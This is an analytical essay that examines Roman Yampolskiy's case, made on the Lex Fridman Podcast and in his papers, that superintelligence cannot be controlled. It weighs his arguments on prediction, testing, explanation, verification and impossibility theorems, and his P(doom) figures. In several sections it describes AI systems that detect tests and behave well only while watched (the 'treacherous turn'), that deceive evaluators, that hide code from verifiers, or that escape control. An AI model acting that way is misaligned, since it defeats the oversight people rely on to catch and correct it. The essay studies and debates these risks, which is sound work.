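# Roman Yampolskiy's case on the Lex Fridman Podcast that superintelligence cannot be controlled

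## What did Yampolskiy tell Lex Fridman, and which outcomes does he fear?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no one can control a superintelligent AI indefinitely, so no one should build one. He made this argument in episode 431 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, released on 2 June 2024 and lasting two hours and 23 minutes. The occasion was his new book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), whose title roughly summarizes his position.

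He came to the subject from computer security. For his doctorate, finished in 2008, he wrote algorithms to detect online poker bots, which were a nuisance to the casinos. He told UofL News in a *Q&A* (2024) that he then realised the bots would only get better. His university traces the term "AI safety" to a paper he published in 2011 on "artificial intelligence safety engineering". At the time he proposed, among other things, that developers should prove mathematically that their systems are safe. In follow-up work he concluded that proofs could bring confidence to 99.9% but never to 100%, and he turned from designing safety mechanisms to studying their limits. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which came out of that change, surveys about 50 results that, he told Fridman, may or may not bear on AI safety.

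In the conversation, narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task, such as predicting how proteins fold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can perform in any domain where a human can, and a superintelligence is better than all humans in all domains. Yampolskiy remarks that people have begun to say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, though he sometimes conflates the two himself. An agent makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a tool does nothing until a person uses it. He gives a pit bull as an example of an agent and a gun as an example of a tool. He defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

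Yampolskiy argues that the problem of controlling superintelligence has no permanent solution. Developers are moving from tools to agents, and the agents keep improving. He thinks people can keep up with the dangers for a while, but eventually the gap between human and AI intelligence will become too wide, and a failure that affects all of humanity allows no second attempt. He sees no good long-term outcome and considers disaster almost certain. He wants developers to stay with narrow AI, which he thinks would supply most of the benefits.

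Fridman pushes back for much of the talk, though about an hour in he explains that a lot of his disagreement is "just playing Devil's Advocate". Some of his objections are clearly his own views. He opens by saying he expects a good future, and near the end he says he fears humans more than AI systems.

In the last half hour, Yampolskiy says the probability that humanity lives in a simulation is close to 100%. He thinks alien civilisations are likely, but no longer believes AI explains why we haven't seen them, because he would expect to see their machines spreading towards Earth. He also says consciousness is the only thing that matters, suggests testing for it with novel optical illusions, and adds that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

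### Extinction by unknown means

Yampolskiy sorts the outcomes he fears into three kinds. X-risk, or existential risk, is that everyone dies. S-risk, or suffering risk, is that everyone suffers so much that they wish they were dead. I-risk, named after the Japanese word *ikigai*, is that people live on without a sense of purpose. He told UofL News in July 2024 that he considers the loss of purpose the best of the three and suffering somewhat worse than extinction.

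When Fridman asks how an AI might kill everyone, Yampolskiy mentions the standard answers of nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, but calls them not that interesting. He says they are how he would do it, whereas a superintelligence would come up with something new. Squirrels planning to kill humans, he says, would never consider the methods that humans can think of. Fridman replies that however strange the plan, there are only a few ways for people to die. The power could go off and resources run short, or people could be killed by weapons or pathogens, and defenders can prepare for each of those. Yampolskiy thinks the options seem limited only because humans can't imagine the others.

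The squirrel comparison supports the conclusion that any list of dangers people draw up will probably be incomplete, but it doesn't show that watching for new pathogens or protecting the power supply would be wasted effort. It also addresses only how a superintelligence might kill people, not why it would. Humans could exterminate squirrels in many ways that no squirrel could foresee, but mostly haven't tried to. The reason to expect a superintelligence to kill people, whether on purpose or as a side effect, comes chiefly from Yampolskiy's arguments about control. His refusal to be specific also makes his case less persuasive in debate. Fridman complains that civilisation is at stake "and yet everything's unpredictable", and a sceptic who asks for a mechanism to examine gets none.

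### Suffering without a limit

With s-risk, the motive comes from people. Yampolskiy lists psychopaths, hackers and doomsday cults, and asks what would happen if someone malevolent wanted to torture all humans for as long as possible. An AI would do this competently, with a better understanding of human biology and the genome than people have. It might also end ageing, and this "functional immortality", as he calls it, would remove the limit that death now places on how long torture can last.

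Fridman doubts that such people exist. The evildoers he has studied seem to have believed they were doing good, and the suffering was a side effect. Yampolskiy points to school shooters, who he says would kill millions if they had the weapons, and Fridman answers that nobody knows that. Even if Yampolskiy is right, the example barely supports s-risk, because shooters want to kill people and the scenario requires someone who wants to keep victims alive.

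A more plausible route comes up two hours into the podcast, when Fridman worries about the people who would hold power over an AGI. Yampolskiy agrees, and thinks the danger is worse than past tyranny because past tyrants all died. A ruler who does not age and has very good surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent without being a sadist. In both versions a human directs the AI with some success, so solving the control problem would not remove this risk and might increase it. Yampolskiy still supports ending ageing, which he recommends to both Fridman and UofL News as a job for narrow AI.

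### The loss of purpose

Yampolskiy describes ikigai to Fridman as work that a person is good at, that earns money and that society needs. If machines do all such work better, artists, writers and scientists lose what gave their lives meaning. He expects this to happen to all jobs, not just 10% of them, within one generation. He thinks that is too fast for society to work out another way of living.

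The term i-risk comes from Yampolskiy's work with Soenke Ziesche, a computer scientist who worked for the United Nations for over 20 years, according to Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*. Their paper *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* defines i-risks as scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, cannot pursue their individual ikigai, or "reason or purpose to live". This is much broader than a satisfying job. The job-centred version of ikigai resembles a Venn diagram popular in the United States, whose elements differ from those in the models of the researchers Kumano and Kamiya, according to Tec de Monterrey's *What is Ikigai?*

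The difference affects how bad i-risk would be. In a later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy write that Western accounts often misinterpret the concept, and they adopt a list of five kinds of ikigai: things worth doing, play, work, learning and teaching. Mass unemployment would remove work and much of teaching, but people could still learn a language or care for a pet. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect people who keep up a craft in their free time to be frustrated when AI does it far better and faster, but they have no figures. The possible indicators they suggest are suicide, drug addiction and *hikikomori*, a form of social withdrawal.

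Fridman replies that chess programs play far better than any human, yet people still play each other and hold tournaments, so they could do the same with other games and leave productivity to the machines. Yampolskiy does not dispute this ("It's an option"). Chess is decent evidence against the frustration that he and Ziesche predict, since much stronger machines have not spoiled the game. It is weak evidence about income, because most people who play chess earn their living in other ways. The example may also miss part of what people mean by purpose. Three of the nine statements in Ikigai-9, a questionnaire that Ziesche and Yampolskiy reproduce, are about mattering to others, including "I feel that I am contributing to someone or to society."

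### The forecast of 99% unemployment

In 2024 Yampolskiy gave Fridman no year for the end of work, but he gave one in *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO released on 4 September 2025. Burleigh reported in *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (2025) that Yampolskiy predicted 99% unemployment within five years, with humans keeping jobs only where customers prefer a human. He predicted that retraining would not help, because AI would take the new jobs too. Burleigh compared this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could take half of white-collar roles in five years and push unemployment up to 20%.

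Fifteen months later, American figures show no such rise in unemployment. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), Rainey reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but that unemployment still fell to 4.0%. The rate would have to double about every ten months to reach 99% by September 2030.

The 4.0% rate makes the job market look better than it is, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Displaced workers could be among those who stopped looking. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for this among recent graduates, whom many expect AI to hit first. They compared graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier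 summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They then repeated the analysis counting everyone who reported wanting a job. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant increase in 2026 on either measure. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work.

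In a 14 October analysis, the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear sign that AI was affecting employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Goldman Sachs thinks the layoffs are only delayed and expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

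None of this refutes the forecast, because it still has almost four years to run and Yampolskiy expects the change to be quick. However, he seems to conflate automation being possible with people losing their jobs. When he says that nearly everything "can be fully automated", he is talking about what machines will be able to do, but unemployment also depends on whether employers use them. On present evidence, 99% unemployment by 2030 looks very unlikely. I-risk would be as serious if the jobs disappeared in 2050.

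### Personal universes and the zoo

Yampolskiy follows Fridman's chess suggestion with a more radical one, which he had published as *Personal Universes* (2019). He designed it for alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. He divides the problem into three tasks: learning each person's values, combining them in a way acceptable to everyone, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will work out how to learn the values, sets aside how to build the system, and concentrates on combining the values, which he considers the hardest task and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests.

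Yampolskiy proposes to avoid combining people's values by giving each person a simulated universe that is indistinguishable from the real one. A superintelligence would keep adjusting each universe to its occupant's values. He tells Fridman that nobody would have to compromise on room temperature, and that two religions claiming the same holy site could each have their own. People could also visit one another or share a universe.

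In notation that is not in his paper, the usual task is to find one world $w$ that is acceptable according to every person's preferences $u_1(w), \dots, u_N(w)$, where $N$ is about 8 billion. Yampolskiy replaces it with $N$ separate tasks, each of which is to find a world $w_i$ that maximizes $u_i(w_i)$ for one person $i$. This works if people care only about their own worlds. But a mother who wants her actual children to do well also cares about their worlds, and a zealot who wants everyone converted cares about everyone's, so they still need to compromise with others. Yampolskiy partly allows for this. He claims an advantage only for people who do not want others to be worse served, and he accepts that people who share a universe will each get a poorer fit.

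The larger gap is the physical world, where the computers are. Yampolskiy tells Fridman that aligning this "substrate" is "the only thing we need to solve". In the paper, he writes that a superintelligence has to run the physical world and share out resources, and that someone has to stop hostile users from sabotaging other people's universes. He leaves the security of all this to future work. But he now says no one can build a superintelligence that people could trust with the physical world indefinitely. He also writes that a failure of the AI would harm only the simulation and its inhabitants, which is hard to accept for the version in which robots look after users' biological bodies.

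The universes may not cure i-risk either. Ziesche and Yampolskiy imagine doctors who find purpose in treating simulated patients. If the patients feel nothing, the doctors are helping no one, and if they do feel, somebody has given the doctors something to do by creating beings who can suffer. Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves raise the possibility of sentient characters and say that nobody must harm them.

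In a fourth bad outcome, people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". Fridman brings it up first, with squirrels that live on dopamine and do not know where they are, and he guesses that most undesirable futures look more like this than like extinction. Yampolskiy accepts it as a possibility. It differs from i-risk because a person could have plenty to do and still have no say in what happens to humanity. Someone living in a personal universe would be in roughly that position, free to arrange everything inside it but dependent on machines outside it, so Yampolskiy's remedy is hard to distinguish from a very comfortable version of this outcome. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one values control for its own sake. Even if humans lose control, it does not follow that they will die.

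## Why does he say superintelligence cannot be controlled, and has he proved it?

When Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers may do a good job with GPT-5, 6 or 7, but the systems keep improving, eventually modify themselves and are exposed to malevolent people, and the safeguards have to keep working through all of this.

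To prove that superintelligence cannot be controlled, Yampolskiy would need a law that rules out every method of control, as the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design for a perpetual motion machine. He does not state one on the podcast. Instead, he describes the tools anyone controlling a superintelligence would need, including prediction, explanation and verification, and argues that each has limits. Every tool has limits, so his case depends largely on how good these ones have to be.

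### Prediction

Yampolskiy's paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) contains a short proof that people cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof covers only complete and exact prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict better than chance. For example, a club player cannot predict the next move of a top chess program, or she would play as well as the program. But she can predict with near certainty that it will win, because she knows its goal.

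Yampolskiy's partial answer is that controllers must predict "all the intermediate steps" as well as the final goal. In chess the intermediate steps hurt nobody, but a system that reliably cured a disease might do terrible things on the way. Still, one can rule out a kind of step without predicting each step. The club player knows that the program will never move a rook diagonally, because the software that runs the board won't accept the move. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can restrict a superintelligence this way in the physical world. He compares guardrails to a fence that he could tunnel under, climb over or walk around.

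He also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of irreducibility, that for some systems the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. He adds that running a superintelligence to find out "may be consequential as well". That is a good reason for caution, but unpredictability alone does not make a system uncontrollable. Chess programs have beaten their programmers for decades, and anyone can still close the program. The chess example would suggest that humanity loses if it and a superintelligence wanted incompatible things, but it does not show that they would, because the conflict in chess comes from the rules.

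### Testing a system that may know about the test

Developers can still test a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Yampolskiy agrees that a test can reveal a problem, such as the system lying to the testers, but he says no test can rule deception out. The system may behave well because it has detected the test, or it may be honest during the test and change after it learns more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI behaving well while it is weak or watched and changing its behaviour later.

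Such a turn can be rational. Yampolskiy says an employee may do best by being honest and following orders, but may do better with a different policy after becoming the boss. An AI capable of escaping might wait a decade while it gathered resources and made backups. It could also turn without having planned to, just as people who grow up in a religious family sometimes read new books and leave the religion.

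Fridman expects early systems to deceive people clumsily, so researchers can catch them and work on prevention. Yampolskiy replies that he is less worried about systems lying now than about systems that change their minds after deployment. He also argues that testers miss abilities they don't think to look for. You could talk to a savant who multiplies 20-digit numbers in his head, he says, and never find out unless you knew to ask.

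Developers have reported that their own models can notice when they are being tested, which was easy to treat as speculation in 2024. Some of these models write in their reasoning that someone is testing them. Such a remark at least alerts the testers, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave once it is over. But these reports make good test results less reassuring.

A small calculation, which is not Yampolskiy's, shows by how much. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a system is dangerous, and $q$ the probability that a dangerous system passes the test. If safe systems always pass, then after a pass

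$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and a test that catches 95% of dangerous systems, so that $q = 5\%$, a pass lowers the probability that the system is dangerous to about 0.6%. If dangerous systems recognise every test and behave, $q = 1$ and the probability stays at 10%. So a test can be very informative without ruling anything out, and Yampolskiy understates this. His argument is strong when nobody knows $q$, which is the case when testing a system that may be better at spotting tests than people are at disguising them. A test before release also offers little protection against a system that becomes dangerous years later, so developers would have to keep watching.

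### Explanation

If developers could read a model's aims from its network, it would matter much less whether the model was putting on an act. Yampolskiy says researchers are making progress on understanding parts of networks, but he thinks full understanding is impossible because the only complete explanation of a model with trillions of connections is the model itself, which no human can take in. Any explanation short enough to grasp leaves things out, like a list of the "Top 10 reasons you got fired", in his comparison. A system that writes its own explanation can also mislead people, perhaps in different ways for different listeners.

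Yampolskiy is right about the size, but control rarely depends on a complete account. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner. A short account can be enough if it includes the dangerous part. For example, a method that reliably showed whether a model was deceiving its user would be very useful, even if it left out nearly everything else about the model. He does not show that such a method is impossible, though he could fairly answer that nobody has one they can trust on a system smarter than themselves.

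He also worries that explaining how a network works could make it easier for the AI to improve itself. If researchers could turn the network's weights into code that people can edit, the AI could edit it too. He therefore doubts that any safety research is free of this risk. This is a reason to be careful about publishing results, but it has no bearing on whether control is possible.

### Verification

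A proof would cover cases that no tester thought of. Yampolskiy calls any person, community or program that checks a proof or a piece of software a verifier, and he has limited trust in them. Peer review, he says, means that two people out of hundreds of thousands said "whatever, publish it". Mathematicians have found errors in theorems that had stood for centuries, and some new proofs are so long that top scholars need years to judge them. Software can help, but it needs verifying too, and so does whatever verifies it, which he calls an "infinite regress of verifiers". He concludes that to verify a new superintelligence, we would already need a safe system of comparable complexity, which we don't have.

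The regress is less serious than it sounds, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the checker can be far simpler than whatever produced the proof. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest of which only five human contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step passes a small core program. People can examine that program once and then reuse it, so they don't have to trust the model that found the proof or be as clever as it is.

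However, Lean checks only that a conclusion follows, not whether it was the right thing to prove. A mathematical conjecture usually comes with an exact statement, whereas "this system will never harm anyone" needs a definition of harm and a description of the world in which the system acts. Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty by asking Fridman: "Are you happy or sad? I can't tell." He sees no way to prove theorems about something he can't determine from across a table.

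*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose many authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, addresses this difficulty. It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Fridman reads out its scale of specifications, from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Yampolskiy calls the work "wonderful research" but says it is not a permanent solution because it still falls short of 100%.

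His objection is strongest at Level 7, which would require someone to write down all human values, and weaker at lower levels. Guaranteeing that an AI running a power station will keep the pressure below some limit requires a good model of the station, but nobody has to define human values. But a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world, and a superintelligence could act far outside any power station.

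Code that rewrites itself is a further problem, because a proof about today's version may not hold for tomorrow's. When Fridman asks whether verifying such a system is possible, Yampolskiy says "No", and adds that the system could hide parts of its code in its surroundings. He rules it out too quickly, because engineers could require a proof with every change and have an outside checker reject any change that lacks one. This scheme is a long way from practical, since engineers would need to stop the system from going around the checker and write proofs about learned networks that nobody today knows how to write. But Yampolskiy gives no reason to think it impossible.

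### "Stop the car" and "Disobey!"

*On Controllability of AI* is more ambitious than the podcast. In it Yampolskiy tries to show that no form of control would be satisfactory, whatever tools people had. He separates four types by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop:

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
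| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and stops at a rest area |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and drives to the gym, because it thinks the passenger needs exercise |

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose a person gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. The AI cannot simply follow this order, so it is not under full control. He compares this with Kurt Gödel's construction of a mathematical statement that its own system cannot prove.

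The logic is sound, but no one can obey a contradictory order. A soldier told to "disobey this order" can't comply, and nobody would say the army had lost control of him. A computer given the same order could print an error message and wait. The paradox rules out control only if control means that a machine must carry out every order anyone could give it. The paradox has nothing to do with intelligence or danger.

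Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is more interesting. He takes up AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people are not us, so the AI would be imposing a hypothetical later humanity's wishes on present people, who might reject them. He seems right that this shouldn't be called "control", but it doesn't follow that the result would be unsafe. Patients often let a doctor decide because the doctor knows what they would choose if they understood the options, and most of them don't think of that better-informed self as a stranger.

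This leaves implicit and aligned control, which Yampolskiy treats as compromises that give up some control and some safety without guaranteeing either. He objects to them at this step only because they are compromises, not because of I-risk, suffering or extinction. But a passenger who tells her car to stop, and whose car waits until it reaches the hard shoulder, has given up very little and would probably say that the car did what she asked. Yampolskiy also argues that humans in control may give malevolent orders, while if an AI is in control, humans are not. The danger of malevolent orders exists with any powerful technology. It is relevant to who should give the orders, and it applies only if the machine would follow them.

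Yampolskiy concedes in the paper that losing control to an AI need not mean an existential catastrophe, since it means only that humans are no longer in charge. He also allows that a sufficiently limited system could be beneficial at limited risk. In the abstract, he promises "arguments as well as supporting evidence" that advanced AI can't be "fully controlled", and observes that nobody has formally established that control is possible. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the word "fully". The lack of a proof that control is possible is a reason to ask developers for evidence, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

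The definition of control matters because people fully control almost nothing. Sawsan Haider, who reaches a similar conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Nobody has that kind of control over a dog or a government department.

The paper has also drawn some criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people who take AI risk seriously write. Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen summarised it there in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*. A reader named Linda objected to a passage near the start which states that, without an effective safety programme, misaligned AGI is "the only outcome we will get". She expected the post to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work.

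### Theorems about all possible programs

Yampolskiy seeks a firmer foundation in impossibility results, which are proofs that something cannot be done given stated assumptions. *Impossibility Results in AI*, his survey with the computer scientist Mario Brcic, cites work ranging from that of Gödel and Alan Turing to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but people still hold elections using methods that fall short of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy found some of the theorems too specific, or too dependent on hidden assumptions, to apply widely. They concluded that the logical impossibility results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

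The results that come closest to his claim are about computability. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this to safety. They imagined a checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always answers correctly whether program $R$ with input $D$ will harm humans. Then they described a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program $T$ and input $I$, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and harms humans if that run ever finishes. So

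$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

The checker would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists. Henry Rice had proved a more general version in 1953, covering every non-trivial property of what programs compute. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world.

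The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must handle every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise reason about particular programs all the time, and they have verified an entire operating system. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. It accepts that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

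The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let $C(m, s)$ mean that method $m$ keeps superintelligence $s$ under control. A theorem about arbitrary programs supports

$$\neg \exists m\, \forall s\; C(m, s),$$

that no single method works for every superintelligence. Yampolskiy needs

$$\forall s\, \neg \exists m\; C(m, s),$$

that for every superintelligence there is no method that works. The second statement is much stronger and does not follow from the first.

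A cautious checker could also avoid Turing's result by approving only programs that it can prove harmless and blocking the rest, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case people must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but they don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. A cautious checker raises only false alarms, though it might block everything useful. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. That claim about usefulness is plausible, but they have no theorem to support it.

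Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, build on the same distinction. They propose starting with a finite set of components that have been proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), shows how this might work for a neural network that always finishes its calculation. If its input is $L$ bits long, one could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs, but at 300 bits, less than a line of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. A more practical design adds a judge, a program that approves or rejects each of the network's outputs, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. The whole system then always satisfies the judge, however badly the network behaves.

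Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if someone runs the network in a loop to make an agent, because the judge checks one output at a time and the loop may never end. They would add a counter that forces the agent to stop. The main difficulty, they say, is writing the judge. The Lean proofs leave the same gap, because a perfect filter for bad outputs is of little use to people who can't define "bad".

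Yampolskiy has two replies to all this. First, he says he is analysing the worst case, as computer scientists commonly do. This is reasonable in security, where an attacker will look for the worst case and use it, but it shows only that control can fail, and he concludes that it must. Second, he says early AGI will in practice be an arbitrary program, since developers will not have designed it to be checkable. He tells Fridman that engineers no longer write such systems but supply data and computing power, "water this plant", and then spend years finding out what has grown.

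The second reply is much better, and for large neural networks it is largely right. Nobody can prove much about what these networks will do in the open world, and the design from Melo and colleagues gets around this only by assuming a judge. In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without a proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but say it is "not obvious" that this practical safety would extend to superintelligence. But the reply changes the claim to one about how companies build AI now, and they could build it differently. Near the end of the podcast, Fridman asks Yampolskiy what might prove him wrong, and he mentions that somebody could find an alternative to neural networks that avoids all the problems he has described. He doesn't see how, but he hasn't ruled it out, as a proof that no design can work would have to.

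## How likely does he think extinction is, and where does the number come from?

Interviewers and news reports tend to introduce Yampolskiy with a number, most often a 99.9% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years. People who work on AI risk use the term P(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills all humans or ends civilisation. Yampolskiy did not give Fridman the 99.9% figure.

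### Who said 99.9%

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the figure comes from the host. In his introduction, Fridman says that the engineers he talks to put P(doom) at around 1 to 20%, others at 70, 80 or 90%, and Yampolskiy at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman then asks for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy replies with his comparison to a perpetual safety machine. He says Fridman is really asking for the chances of creating the most complex software ever "on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He plainly thinks those chances are tiny, but he gives no number. He says "99.9" only once, more than an hour later, when discussing how much confidence a proof of safety can provide.

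Altchek reported in the Business Insider article *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us* that Yampolskiy told Fridman he "pegs it as 99.9% within the next hundred years". Fridman did ask about the next hundred years, but neither man says 99.9% in answer to that question. Later accounts have repeated the figure as something Yampolskiy said on the podcast.

Yampolskiy had already given a figure with many nines before the episode. In spring 2024, Elon Musk said in a debate at the Abundance Summit that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20%, and that the likely benefits outweighed it. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that Yampolskiy found Musk "a bit too conservative" and put the odds at 99.999999%. Fridman may have had this figure in mind when he spoke of many more nines.

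A 99.9% chance of extinction leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, while 99.999999% leaves 1 in 100 million. If both figures were serious estimates, Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of survival would have risen 100,000-fold between the spring and June. It seems more likely that the number of nines means very little.

He has more or less confirmed this. Geoff Nielson, the host of Digital Disruption, asks him in an undated interview, *Roman Yampolskiy*, whether 99.99% is right or is missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy says, because he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his, and each reason logically adds another nine. He may be half joking. Taken literally, the rule would require each new reason to be independent of all the others and to have a 90% chance of killing everyone by itself. Most reasons for expecting doom are not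 independent, since they start from a superintelligence that nobody can control.

By September 2026 he no longer defended the figure as a measurement. When Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification (2026), asked whether his 99% had changed, he said that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the individual nines have no meaning. Similarly, someone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would say zero. The show notes, *Don’t Build Gods*, describe the 99% as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast".

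That is probably the fairest way to read it. But people can be wrong about what is impossible, and this limits how high the number can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that Yampolskiy's argument contains a serious mistake, and $d$ the probability of extinction if it does. Even if a sound argument would make extinction certain,

$$P(\text{extinction}) = 1 - \varepsilon(1-d).$$

With $d = 50\%$, a P(doom) of 99.9% allows a 1 in 500 chance of a serious mistake, and 99.999999% allows 1 in 50 million. Very few arguments deserve that much trust. Yampolskiy should agree, since he distrusts even long-established proofs. He also tells Nielson that one reason he doesn't say 100% is that his own proofs may contain a mistake. Given the gap between the published theorems and his conclusion, a 1 in 500 chance of error looks much too low.

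### Whether the number assumes that someone builds it

Yampolskiy's number could describe what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, or it could include the chance that nobody does. It helps to write the steps separately:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{no control} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{no control}).$$

This leaves out the case where people control a superintelligence and use it to kill everyone. The product cannot be larger than any of its factors, so a P(doom) of 99.9% requires each of the three factors to be at least 99.9%.

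His prediction is usually conditional on superintelligence being built. He tells Fridman that he sees no good long-term outcome if "we create general superintelligences," and he sets the same condition with Hagens. With Nielson, however, he gives a second reason for stopping short of 100%, a tiny chance that people will decide to develop advanced AI tools instead, so that number seems to account for whether superintelligence is built at all.

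The unconditional version is hard to believe. At 99.99%, it leaves less than 1 chance in 10,000 for everything that might prevent superintelligence, including the ban Yampolskiy wants and a catastrophe that stops the production of advanced chips. He told Fridman that such a catastrophe is one way he could be wrong. He also told Hagens he saw positive signs, such as the American government banning a few models and leaders of top laboratories suggesting they might be open to pausing. If we take those signs seriously, we should put the chance that superintelligence is built well below 99.99%.

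He expects superintelligence soon. In 2024 he told Fridman that prediction markets pointed to 2026 for AGI. In September 2026 he told Hagens that the laboratories would probably reach superintelligence the following year, then explained that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could start around then. He did not know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

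Yampolskiy argues least for the third factor, and he concedes in his 2020 paper on controllability that losing control need not mean an existential catastrophe. In an interview for the podcast Triggernometry (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Konstantin Kisin pressed him on why an AGI would hurt people at all. Yampolskiy answered that it wouldn't have to hate them. He said it might freeze the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn the planet into fuel, and people would die as a side effect. He called these hypotheticals "not grounded in anything" and said his point was that the system has no built-in concern for human safety.

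This is a good reason to think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous, but a weaker reason to think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Yampolskiy says in the same interview that models learn whatever is in their data, including libraries and stories, and such training might leave a system with a partial or distorted concern for people rather than none. That could still end terribly, perhaps with people kept like animals in a zoo or suffering endlessly, which he also fears. But if he takes those outcomes seriously, extinction alone can't have a 99.9% probability, and the figure makes more sense as the chance that something very bad happens.

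### A billion decisions a second

If a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, Yampolskiy tells Fridman, "you're still going to deal with a problem" even after very good verification. He does not work this out, but the sum is short. A century has about $3.2 \times 10^9$ seconds, so the system makes $N \approx 3.2 \times 10^{18}$ decisions. If each has the same independent probability $p$ of a fatal error, the chance of getting through the century is

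$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

For even odds of surviving the century, the chance $p$ that any one decision is catastrophic has to be about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, because the test would need about as many decisions as would be made in the whole century. If this is the right model, Yampolskiy is right that near-perfect safety isn't enough.

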